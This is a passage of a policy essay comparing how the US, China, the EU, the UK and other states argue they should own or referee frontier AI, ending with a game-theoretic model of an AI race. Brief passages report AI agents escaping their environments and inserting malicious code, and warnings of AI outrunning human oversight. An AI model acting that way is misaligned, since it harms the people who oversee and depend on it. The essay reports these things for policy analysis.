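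Outside readers have disagreed about how ambitious China's five-year plan is. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) describes technological dominance as a core goal of the government's national security policy. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects the bid for AI leadership with a promise of "extraordinary measures". The nearest phrase in the translated plan is "unconventional measures", which applies to six other priorities, such as integrated circuits and basic software. AI depends on both, so the link is real but indirect. Overall, the plan is very ambitious about technology and treats AI mainly as something to spread through the economy.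 One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* saw the same preference earlier, in the government's choice to widen access to computing power and data rather than back a few chosen companies in pursuit of AGI.

The domestic texts also show that the Communist Party directs China's AI policy. Its Central Committee drew up a proposal for the Five-Year Plan in October 2025 (translated by CSET), and the government wrote the plan to fit it. The plan's first core principle is that the Party should direct every part of the country's development. On July 30, 2026, two weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the Politburo called for deeper work on AI+ and a better system for governing AI, according to People's Daily's *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026). None of the three texts for foreign readers mentions the Party. Its control over AI policy bears on who could hold China to account,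 which matters to governments that accept China's offer of cooperation.

### Whether the two sets conflict

Mok thinks officials wrote the 2025 plan "to put the best foot forward" abroad, and that the real strategy for winning is in the domestic planning documents. He is right that the emphasis differs, but officials publish both sets of documents, and both include cooperation and competition. The State Council endorsed open-source sharing in 2017. Xi told the Politburo, in the same session where he spoke of superiority, that AI could be an international public good and that China should help the Global South. The Five-Year Plan includes support for WAICO and for AI in developing countries. Three days before the Shanghai speech, Zhang and colleagues quoted Xi's 2018 remark that AI was a means of winning the initiative in global technological competition, then praised China's public goods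 a few paragraphs later, evidently seeing no contradiction.

Xi has joined the two in his own way. In November 2026 he hosted the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, in Shenzhen. He told foreign executives there that the Five-Year Plan was a "list of opportunities" and an invitation to cooperate (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The next day he asked the leaders of the member economies for an "open ecosystem for innovation" and a nondiscriminatory environment for cooperation (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC*, 2026).

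A country can share its AI and still seek to lead, because sharing can bring influence. Engineers who learn on Chinese models will probably go on using them, and standards tend to follow what engineers already use. The White House reasoned similarly when it backed open-weight models "founded on American values". If sharing is a way to gain the lead, China's willingness to share is no evidence that it isn't seeking the lead.

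The texts are harder to reconcile in three places. Officials condemn technological monopolies abroad, while the Five-Year Plan seeks a dominant position and aims to strengthen China's advantages in rare earths, a group of metals that other countries' electronics makers need. In the 2023 initiative, officials asked major powers to be prudent about military AI, yet the plan prioritizes what Janes, a defense publisher, calls the army's transition to "intelligentised" warfare. An army could adopt AI prudently, but foreigners have no good way to check whether China's does. And Xi objects to others stretching national security to cover AI, although the State Council treated AI as a matter of national security in 2017.

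A defender of China would answer that the competitive language is a response to American pressure, but that pressure can't explain why Chinese leaders wanted to lead. The State Council set its 2030 goal five years before the main chip controls of October 2022, and DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades. The pressure can explain why they now want their own chips so urgently, since, as the paper also notes, this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

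The 2023 initiative and the Five-Year Plan would conflict most sharply if China pulled ahead. A country that is six months behind loses little by publishing its models, because its rival already has better ones, and it gains users all over the world. If it were six months ahead, publishing them would give away part of its advantage. Suppose a Chinese company built the best model in the world, with obvious military uses. An official who followed the initiative would want it released on open-source terms. One who followed the Plan would probably want to protect it, and could point out that China had only ever promised to share "non-sensitive" technology. What China does while it is behind is weak evidence of which policy it would follow if it led.

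### The case at its strongest

The best version of the Chinese case doesn't require anyone to trust the Chinese government. It begins with a country that will never lead in AI, such as Ghana. The leading country could harm Ghana by cutting off technology that its hospitals and banks rely on, or by writing rules that suit only itself. Open-weight models reduce the first danger, because nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that a Ghanaian ministry has already downloaded. Universal forums reduce the second, because Ghana has a seat in the UN and would have none in a club of American allies. A leader that publishes its models and accepts such forums gives up some of its power to coerce, so it threatens other countries less than one that does neither.

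The contrast with China rests partly on what American officials have said and done. The White House seeks global dominance in AI, and Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* recalls that the United States had also refused to sign the previous year's summit statement in Paris.

This argument is a counterpart to the American claim that U.S. leaders are safer because courts and voters at home can check their power. In the Chinese version, a leader is safer when foreigners already hold the technology and have a say in the rules. To a Ghanaian, the Chinese kind of protection has more obvious appeal.

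It is less clear how much protection a downloaded model gives. It would keep working if releases stopped, but the ministry would fall further behind every year. The ministry would also still need chips, electricity and engineers, and might have to get them from the same supplier. Beijing cannot take back a downloaded model, which protects Ghana, but this also means that nobody can recall a dangerous one from the terrorists and criminal groups that worried the hosts in Shanghai. Ghana would have to weigh a smaller risk of coercion against a larger risk of misuse.

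How well universal forums protect small countries depends on whether they can make decisions the leading state dislikes. Chinese officials have consistently asked for decisions by consensus and respect for national sovereignty. Under those rules, Ghana and China could each block a decision that hurt it, but neither could make the other stop doing something. A seat in such a forum gives a small country useful information and a useful hearing, but very little power to restrain a leading state.

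The argument also favors any state that shares its models and submits to common rules, so it would favor the United States if the United States did both and China stopped. It therefore depends on what each country does with its models and in international bodies, much of which outsiders can observe.

### The Chinese claims to be tested

The Chinese case comes down to eight claims, several of which answer an American claim directly:

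1. China treats AI as an international public good and shares more of it with other countries than the United States does.
2. China's companies publish strong open-weight models, so countries that build on Chinese AI don't need anyone's permission to keep using it.
3. China helps developing countries build AI capacity of their own and respects their sovereignty while doing so.
4. China accepts the United Nations as the main place for governing AI, while the United States rejects global governance.
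5. China gives development and security equal weight, while the United States puts winning first.
6. China will make sure that AI always remains under human control.
7. The United States stretches national security to hold other countries back in AI, and China does not.
8. A Chinese lead would threaten other countries less than an American one, because China shares its technology and works through universal forums.

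## The cases made by the EU, the UK and other states

American and Chinese officials aim much of their argument at governments that have little or no frontier AI of their own. Most of those governments say that they are well placed to write rules for the most capable models and to check that developers follow them, and they seldom say that their own country should build and control those models.

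A state can claim that it should own frontier AI, deciding what to build and who may use it, or that it should act as referee, setting limits on owners and looking for breaches. Both are stewardship claims, but the referee's is about who should control the rules. A would-be owner has to show that it would use great power well, whereas a would-be referee has to show that it understands the technology, favours none of the owners and can enforce its rulings. Only one state at a time can lead in AI, but several can share the refereeing, so mid-sized countries can all claim to be good referees without contradicting each other.

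### Trust through law in the EU

The EU has relied on law more than anyone else. Its AI Act of 2024 applies in all 27 member countries. Under its first article, the Act is meant to improve the working of the EU's internal market, encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. The EU's treaties give it wider powers over trade than over rights, which may be why the market comes first.

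The Act sorts AI by the risk it poses. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of scoring people on their social behaviour. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must document them, check the data and provide for human oversight, though the EU has postponed these duties. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't cover AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

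The argument that this law makes AI more trustworthy goes roughly as follows. A job applicant can't inspect the system that ranks them, and its developer would lose money by admitting to a fault. Penalties for cutting corners give the applicant a reason to trust the system even if they doubt the developer's good character. AI sold under such a law therefore deserves more trust than AI sold without one, provided the authorities enforce the law.

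The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based, so an American model on sale in Paris falls under the same rules as a French one. If the law makes AI trustworthy, it does so for both. This argument therefore gives Europeans a reason to want European rules, but not European models.

European officials often combine the two. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, said it was determined to make the EU "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence" and that the race for leadership was "far from over". It listed the AI Act among Europe's strengths, as a way of "ensuring AI is trustworthy and aligned with EU values", but conceded that smaller companies needed help to comply with it. It also wanted to build up to five "gigafactories", data centers with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each, compared with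 about 25,000 in the best European public facilities at the time.

Two months later the Commission was writing for foreigners as well, and its tone changed. *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025), which the Commission issued jointly with the EU's foreign policy chief, says that AI "cannot be reduced to the quest for supremacy among advanced AI powers" and calls the EU "a reliable and predictable partner". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the International Digital Strategy* that no country or region could lead the technological revolution alone. Neither text names the unreliable partners, so readers are left to make the comparison themselves, as they are in the Chinese texts.

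The European Commission also proposed to help trusted countries set up computing facilities linked to European ones, to give partners access to models for projects on climate, health and farming, and to combine connectivity, AI and training in a "Tech Business Offer". Kratsios and Xi have made similar offers, also with assurances about the buyer's sovereignty.

The EU's plan to export its rules is more distinctive. The Commission said it would promote its approach to regulation abroad and use its standards system to gain influence over international standards. A technical standard can settle, for example, what counts as an adequate safety test, and companies that already meet it have a head start. The Commission openly said it wanted standards to make European industry more competitive. A foreign government could accept EU standards as good protection and still notice that the EU expected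 some benefit for its own industry.

### From independence to pacing the frontier

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has since moved away from the idea that Europe must own the leading models. In her September 2025 annual speech, she called European AI "essential for our future independence", according to Tech Policy Press's *State of the Union 2025* (2025). A year later she said, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology", and argued that Europe could still get the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift.

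In the 2026 speech she also said that Europe should "pace the frontier". She cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and said that the heads of the most advanced companies were themselves calling for a slowdown on self-improving models. Her first proposed step was modest. According to *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission's summary of her initiatives, the Commission will invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts. It will also work with like-minded partners to evaluate models, verify what developers do and give early warning of danger. She named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners.

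Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, thought the speech unusually direct, but he told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also wanted to know what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, was more critical, saying von der Leyen had copied the rhetoric of Anthropic's Amodei almost wholesale. Her complaint raises a question about the EU's neutrality if it takes the idea for a rule from a company it regulates, although the idea could still be a good one.

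Elsewhere in her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen relied on a different premise, that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans". Any people could say the same of itself. The premise gives each region a reason to avoid depending on others, but it gives nobody outside Europe a reason to prefer a European lead, so it isn't a stewardship claim.

By the end of November, the Commission's own envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, had warned that Europe was "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI and had 12 to 18 months to gain momentum, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He had planned to report in March 2027 but decided that AI was moving too fast to wait. He wanted Europe to lead in developing and using industrial AI responsibly, to raise its share of the world's AI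 computing power from under 5 percent to 15 percent by 2030, and to develop its own language models for research and cybersecurity. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that he also asked for simpler rules and faster certification. Simpler rules can protect people just as well, but Europe's claim to be responsible depends heavily on its rules, so the claim would be weaker if the Commission removed protections.

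### The British case

British governments have based their case on expertise more than on law. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on the risks.

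The week before, Sunak had said that governments should do the testing because companies shouldn't mark their own homework and only states had the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. He also said the UK would not rush to regulate, and instead set up a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies to test new models before and after release. The companies took part voluntarily, so AISI's access depended on their consent.

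Keir Starmer's Labour government changed the emphasis in January 2025 with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote. Clifford wanted the UK to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier and at least twenty times as much public computing power for research by 2030. He supported AISI but also saw light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries. A month later the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. In the same week the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and shifted its focus towards crime and national security.

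Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has put refereeing first again. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI might begin to improve itself without human direction. AISI's directors had written to him that capabilities could outrun human oversight, though they remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails:

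1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public hear about the risks.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

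Burnham wants to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when the UK chairs the G20. The group's leaders will meet that November, but he admitted to MPs that the world couldn't wait that long to act, The Straits Times reports. Before then, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries that want to check frontier models, and to the companies that build them.

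Burnham's case has two premises. The first is that the UK knows how to test AI. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the UK's institute has a reputation as a world leader and a budget about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year. The second is that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Donald Trump is elected too, and according to ABC News, he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham, by contrast, also wants outside experts to check the work, which is his third guardrail.

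The democratic premise is hard to reconcile with the G20, whose members include China and Saudi Arabia. Citizens of those countries can't vote their governments out. If only elected governments should shape AI, Burnham is seeking the agreement of some governments that should have no say. He may have meant only that governments should decide rather than companies, but then the word "elected" adds nothing to the argument.

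The first guardrail should be the easiest to agree on, because Chinese officials have said since 2023 that AI must remain under human control, and a government can endorse that principle without changing anything. The second and third would demand more, since outsiders would probably notice if a country's companies hid incidents or turned the experts away. The UK would also be asking for commitments it has not yet put into its own law. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.

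### India, Canada and Russia

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, suggests why so many countries prefer to act as referees in AI. It compares governments by how directly the state controls AI and how far a few private companies hold the power in the industry. In China the state is strong and companies serve its aims, and CERRE thinks Trump has moved American federal policy closer to that model. "Middle powers" such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore can't do the same, because the companies that matter to them are mostly foreign. They therefore favour international agreement and soft law, meaning rules that courts can't enforce.

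CERRE recommends that the EU join the middle powers in a "credible countermodel", with moderate state control and more competition between companies. Amazon and Microsoft gave the project support or input, which is a reason for some caution about its advice to keep state control moderate. But CERRE also recommends enforcing competition law against concentrated power, which the two companies might not welcome.

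India made its case as host of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the first in the series that began at Bletchley to take place in the Global South. The summit's Sanskrit theme was welfare and happiness for all. Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented a vision called MANAV, an acronym that spells the Hindi word for human, which combined national sovereignty and wide access with ethics and accountability. His first premise is that India can speak for poorer countries because it faces the same problems. His second is that India knows how to build cheap digital systems for very large numbers of people. He had argued the second premise at the Paris summit a year earlier, and outsiders can check it, since hundreds of millions of Indians use the country's public payments system.

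Indian officials ask for a share of the technology and a role in writing the rules, but they show less interest in enforcing them and have not offered to police frontier AI. Their guidelines of November 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and included "innovation over restraint" as a principle. Xi, like Indian officials, claims to help and speak for the Global South. India can add that it is a democracy, whereas China has strong models to give away.

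Canada's claim begins with its scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the work behind modern AI at Canadian universities, and in 2017 Canada became one of the first countries with a national AI strategy. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (dominant states and giant cloud companies).

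Carney took a step in that direction on October 30, when he and EU leaders announced a digital trade agreement, proposals for investment in digital infrastructure and closer cooperation between regulators. *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) describes the summit as a response to worsening relations with Washington, though neither side named the United States. Carney's argument rests only on the claim that several countries buying AI together can get terms that none could get alone, which would be true whether or not Canadians were especially wise about AI.

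On September 1, 2017, President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". People usually quote only that remark, but he also said that nobody should have a monopoly, and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. The first remark resembles Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", which came nine years later. The second is a stewardship claim about ownership, and it closely resembles China's promise of public goods. Russia has no company at the frontier, so Putin has not had to show whether he would share a lead.

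### Refereeing and owning together

The other four put refereeing, or at least a share in writing the rules, ahead of owning the frontier when they address foreign audiences. But all of them still want some AI of their own:

| State | What it wants to referee | What it wants to own |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI sold in its market, and international standards | Large data centers, chips and its own models |
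| UK | Safety tests of frontier models, and a G20 compact | National champions and more public computing power |
| India | Fairer access for poorer countries | Models that work in Indian languages |
| Canada | Common rules among like-minded democracies | Computing power under Canadian control |
| Russia | Little, beyond opposing monopoly | The lead, with a promise to share it |

A country can want some AI at home and still act as a referee. A ministry may want a model that runs on local servers because it fears losing access, which is a far smaller ambition than leading the world. The conflict of interest becomes serious when a government sets the safety rules for a market in which it is also trying to create a national champion. Clifford's plan for the UK and the Commission's plan of April 2025 both pointed that way.

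### Whether weakness makes the claim cheap or credible

A country with no frontier companies loses little by calling for strict limits, because the limits mostly burden foreigners. This was part of Vance's complaint about European regulation. Von der Leyen's timing also looks suspicious, because it was already clear that Europeans weren't developing the frontier when she told them they didn't need to.

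A call for strict rules from a country without a leading AI company is weak evidence that its government is sincere. As with a state's claim to be the safest, an opportunistic government would make the call almost as often as a sincere one. The call would be stronger evidence from a country with a leading company. Suppose a sincere government there would still demand strict rules 80 percent of the time, but an opportunistic one only 20 percent, because the rules would restrict its own company. An outsider who thought the two equally likely would then raise the probability of sincerity from 50 to 80 percent on hearing the demand.

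The history is less damaging to these governments than it might seem. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when it still hoped that Europe could lead, so European regulation wasn't simply a response to falling behind. British policy shifted from overseeing AI to building it and back in three years, while the country's position at the frontier barely changed. Changes of prime minister and the alarm about AI in 2026 probably explain more of those shifts than Britain's weakness in AI does.

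The Act also imposes costs on European companies, so Europe has faced a small version of the harder test, with mixed results so far. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the technology industry to deregulate. Her defenders could answer that the Act's core duties remain. But the EU has loosened its rules when they became expensive at home, which is better evidence about it than its speeches.

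Weaker states do have one advantage as testers, because they have less stake in which company wins. American officials test models from companies that their president wants to win, and Chinese officials are in a similar position. British testers have less reason to care whether OpenAI or Anthropic does better, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The advantage is much smaller when the contest is between the United States and China. The UK is a close American ally and shares intelligence with Washington, and von der Leyen's "like-minded partners" don't include Beijing. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why American allies should judge a contest between America and China. India buys from both sides and belongs to neither, so it has a stronger claim to neutrality, but it has invested less in testing.

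A referee that is weak in AI also depends on others for it. In June 2026 the American authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. On June 17 von der Leyen told a G7 meeting in Evian that Europe and the United States needed to be "strong partners in AI" so that Europeans could safely use the best models, according to *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* in Hürriyet Daily News. The models returned on July 1, as the legal publication Lawfare reported in October. A government that needs its suppliers' goodwill may hesitate to rule against them. AISI faces a similar problem with every developer that gives it access voluntarily.

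The EU's main defence against this is its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence the "Brussels effect". Companies that want European customers follow European rules, and often apply them everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. A developer that made $5 billion a year in Europe, for example, would comply with rules that cost it $1 billion. Whether people elsewhere benefit depends on the rule. A developer can confine a content filter to Europe, but what it learns from testing a model for dangerous abilities applies wherever the model is on sale. Europe should therefore find it easier to export safety testing than rules about what models may say.

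A race between developers weakens this influence. If a European test takes three months, the developer can sell its model in the rest of the world first. The delay would cost it about $1.25 billion in European profits, which it might accept to stay ahead of a competitor. The test would then come too late to prevent an accident elsewhere, because most of the world would already have the model.

Competence is the other difficulty. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate models, builds on itself, so Europe needs technical depth even if it doesn't race. AISI's budget of about $80 million a year is roughly one nine-thousandth of the planned American infrastructure spending that Kratsios cited in New Delhi. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the ratio overstates the problem. But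 AISI has to hire from the same small group of researchers as the companies.

The British government has at least funded its claim. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, though it didn't say how much would go to testing. An institute that tests foreign models and publishes its findings costs far more than a call for guardrails and is easier for outsiders to judge. Weakness in frontier AI therefore undermines the call much more than the institute's work.

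### The claims of these states to be tested

1. AI sold under the EU's binding law deserves more trust than AI sold where no such law protects people's rights.
2. The EU is a more reliable partner in AI than the United States or China because it commits itself to rules and doesn't seek supremacy.
3. Europe can help to control the dangers of frontier AI without developing the frontier itself.
4. The UK has the scientific competence to check frontier models that companies in other countries build.
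5. Elected governments should set the limits on AI, with independent experts to check that developers keep to them.
6. India speaks for the Global South on AI better than either leading power does.
7. Middle powers such as Canada can protect themselves, by acting together, from dependence on American or Chinese AI.
8. A state without frontier companies is a more impartial referee than a state that has them.
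9. Russia would share its AI with the whole world if it took the lead.

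## Does a rival's ambition justify racing?

Burnham's guardrails and von der Leyen's plan to pace the frontier will work only if the countries that build frontier AI are willing to slow down. People who accept the race argument think the United States can't afford to, because China would take the lead. With "we" standing for whichever state is speaking, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody could soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human being.
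2. The state that controlled it first could dominate all the others.
3. The world would be much worse off if our rival got there first than if we did.
4. Our rival is racing to get there first, or soon will be.
5. Racing would improve our chances by enough to justify the extra danger.

Supporters conclude that we ought to race. Four of the premises adapt the assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found behind calls to race. Speakers often leave out the premise about extra danger, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one whose main aim in frontier AI is to go faster and reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

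### The argument with the names swapped

The premises that superintelligence is near and that it would bring dominance do not depend on which country is considering them, so they are as plausible in Beijing as in Washington. The premise that the rival's victory would be much worse is the stewardship claim itself, and officials on both sides make it. Whether it is truer of one state depends on how carefully each state tests its AI, how well its people can hold their government to account and how it treats other countries.

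Swapping the names matters most for the premise that the rival is racing. An American who says China is racing to superintelligence has to infer it from plans that mostly concern something else, while a Chinese official who says the same of the United States can quote Trump's slogans, the White House's Action Plan or the proposal to Congress for a Manhattan Project. Judging by public statements alone, the Chinese official's claim is better supported.

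American policy is less consistent than American speeches about winning the AI race. A government whose main aim was to win wouldn't loosen its export controls, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that Washington has done so repeatedly, for instance by letting NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

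### A race between two states

A small model shows what the argument leaves out. Suppose states A and B could each build superintelligence, and each can either take care or race. Each values being first at 1, its rival being first at 0.4, and a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI at 0. So each state thinks its rival would be a much worse steward than itself, but far better than catastrophe.

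Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both are careful, 25 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Two careful states are equally likely to be first, and so are two racing states. A state that races alone is first 90 percent of the time. The expected value for each state is then:

*value = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (chance of being first × 1 + chance that the rival is first × 0.4)*

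If both are careful, that is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.63. The other results come out the same way:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 0.63, B gets 0.63 | A gets 0.345, B gets 0.705 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.705, B gets 0.345 | A gets 0.42, B gets 0.42 |

All the inputs are invented. If B is careful, A gains 0.075 by racing (0.705 instead of 0.63), and if B races, A gains the same amount by racing too (0.42 instead of 0.345). B is in the same position, so both race and end up with 0.42, although they could have had 0.63 by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use one with the same ranking of outcomes to describe how supporters of racing see the world.

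If A's stewardship claim is true, the whole world would be much better off with A in front, so A's figures are also the world's. The world still gets 0.63 if both states are careful and 0.42 if both race. Even if A were certain to win an all-out race, the world would get only 0.6 × 1, or 0.60, because there is only a 0.6 chance that A would keep control of its superintelligence. That is less than the 0.63 the world gets from an even contest between two careful states.

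This result depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. Someone who valued it at less than a third, rather than at 0.4, would prefer an all-out race that A was certain to win. If the race had even odds, mutual racing would beat mutual restraint only for someone who thought the rival's victory was worse than catastrophe by more than A's victory was better than catastrophe. Some people do talk that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could return, with officials accepting a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

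In the model, the better steward has a reason to race alone, because 0.705 is the highest figure in the table. But A can't choose that outcome by itself, because B also believes it is the better steward and can raise its own figure from 0.345 to 0.42 by racing too.

### What verification would change

Trust wouldn't solve the problem, because A gains by racing even if it is sure that B will be careful. A will hold back only if it expects B to find out and respond. Suppose the two states have agreed to be careful and A is thinking of racing in secret. If nobody notices, A gains 0.075. If inspectors notice early enough for B to race as well, A's payoff falls by 0.21 to 0.42. A therefore does better by keeping the agreement if the inspectors have more than about a 26 percent chance of catching it in time. On these numbers, even quite unreliable verification could hold the agreement together.

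Chinese intentions matter if China's choice depends on what the United States does, but not in a single round of the game, where racing is better for the United States whatever China does. Suppose that China either will race whatever happens or will do whatever the United States does. An American government that holds back gets 0.345 in the first case and 0.63 in the second, while one that races gets 0.42 in both. By a similar calculation, holding back is better on average unless the chance that China will race whatever happens exceeds about 74 percent. For an official who sees no value in a world where China is first, the threshold falls to 40 percent.

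The race argument has some merit. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. But they deny that anyone can be certain of this, and they argue that a state can influence whether its opponent races.

The other big uncertainty is how much danger racing adds. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for safety research, make developers more secretive and discourage the two countries from working together on safety. It could also make war more likely, since each side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. In the model, all the harm from mutual racing comes from the extra catastrophes, so someone who thought that racing added no danger would have no reason to prefer restraint.

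### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are in a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. They also say that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied where the idea of the race came from. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and from there to lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think that some of these people believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which they compare to earlier groups that had inside knowledge, stood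 to gain from confrontation, and overstated a foreign threat.

This is good evidence about why Americans believe in the race, but weaker evidence about China. An interested party can be right, and a Chinese program could exist without any Chinese official promoting the story. The actions of Chinese leaders and companies are better evidence about China.

Several facts do point towards racing. Xi told the Politburo that he wanted to "win superiority" in AI, and the current Five-Year Plan calls for exploring paths to general AI. Some Chinese companies are more explicit than the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. NBC News reported the following month that this kind of talk was attracting notice in Washington. A country about six months behind is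 also close enough for a sprint to make sense.

However, China's Five-Year Plan treats AI mainly as something to spread through the economy. Chinese companies also publish many of their strongest models, although this is weak evidence about China's ambitions while it is behind.

China's chip purchases also offer some evidence of its ambitions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best NVIDIA chips it can buy under license, because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that cared about reaching superintelligence first would probably take every good chip it could get. But Bessent had a political interest in showing that sales to China were small. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centers abroad. The Commerce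 Department had moved that same week to restrict this, which suggests American officials thought the demand was considerable.

The evidence supports the view that China wants to lead in the AI industry and to stop depending on American chips, and that some of its companies want superintelligence. It falls far short of showing a 74 percent chance that China will race whatever the United States does. It might not even support 40 percent, though a reasonable person could disagree, since so much would happen out of sight. Rendall and colleagues add that the American story could be self-fulfilling, because Chinese leaders may feel they have to race if they believe Americans are racing.

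### Keeping a lead in order to be careful

Some supporters of an American lead accept that superintelligence could escape control, and see this as a reason to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the leader could "cash in" part of its lead by spending more time on making AI safe, then use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

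In the model, this amounts to A racing alone until it is well ahead and then slowing down. If that brought the chance of catastrophe back to 10 percent, the value for A would be 0.9 × 0.94, or about 0.85, which is better than anything in the table. The proposal works only if B doesn't join the race or attack, and A actually slows down once it is ahead.

Rendall and colleagues question Aschenbrenner's apparent assumptions that China wouldn't start a war to prevent an American superintelligence, and that Washington could then pressure Beijing into accepting its preferred regime or disarm it at an acceptable cost. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. The last criticism is a little unfair to the 2025 Action Plan, which recommended research on controlling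 models, but Trump hasn't said that he would give up any of the American lead for the sake of control.

OpenAI has already faced a small version of the choice. In 2023, when it had the strongest public model, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly didn't keep the promise. One company's conduct doesn't prove that a government would do the same, but any leader can use the rival behind it as an excuse to put off slowing down.

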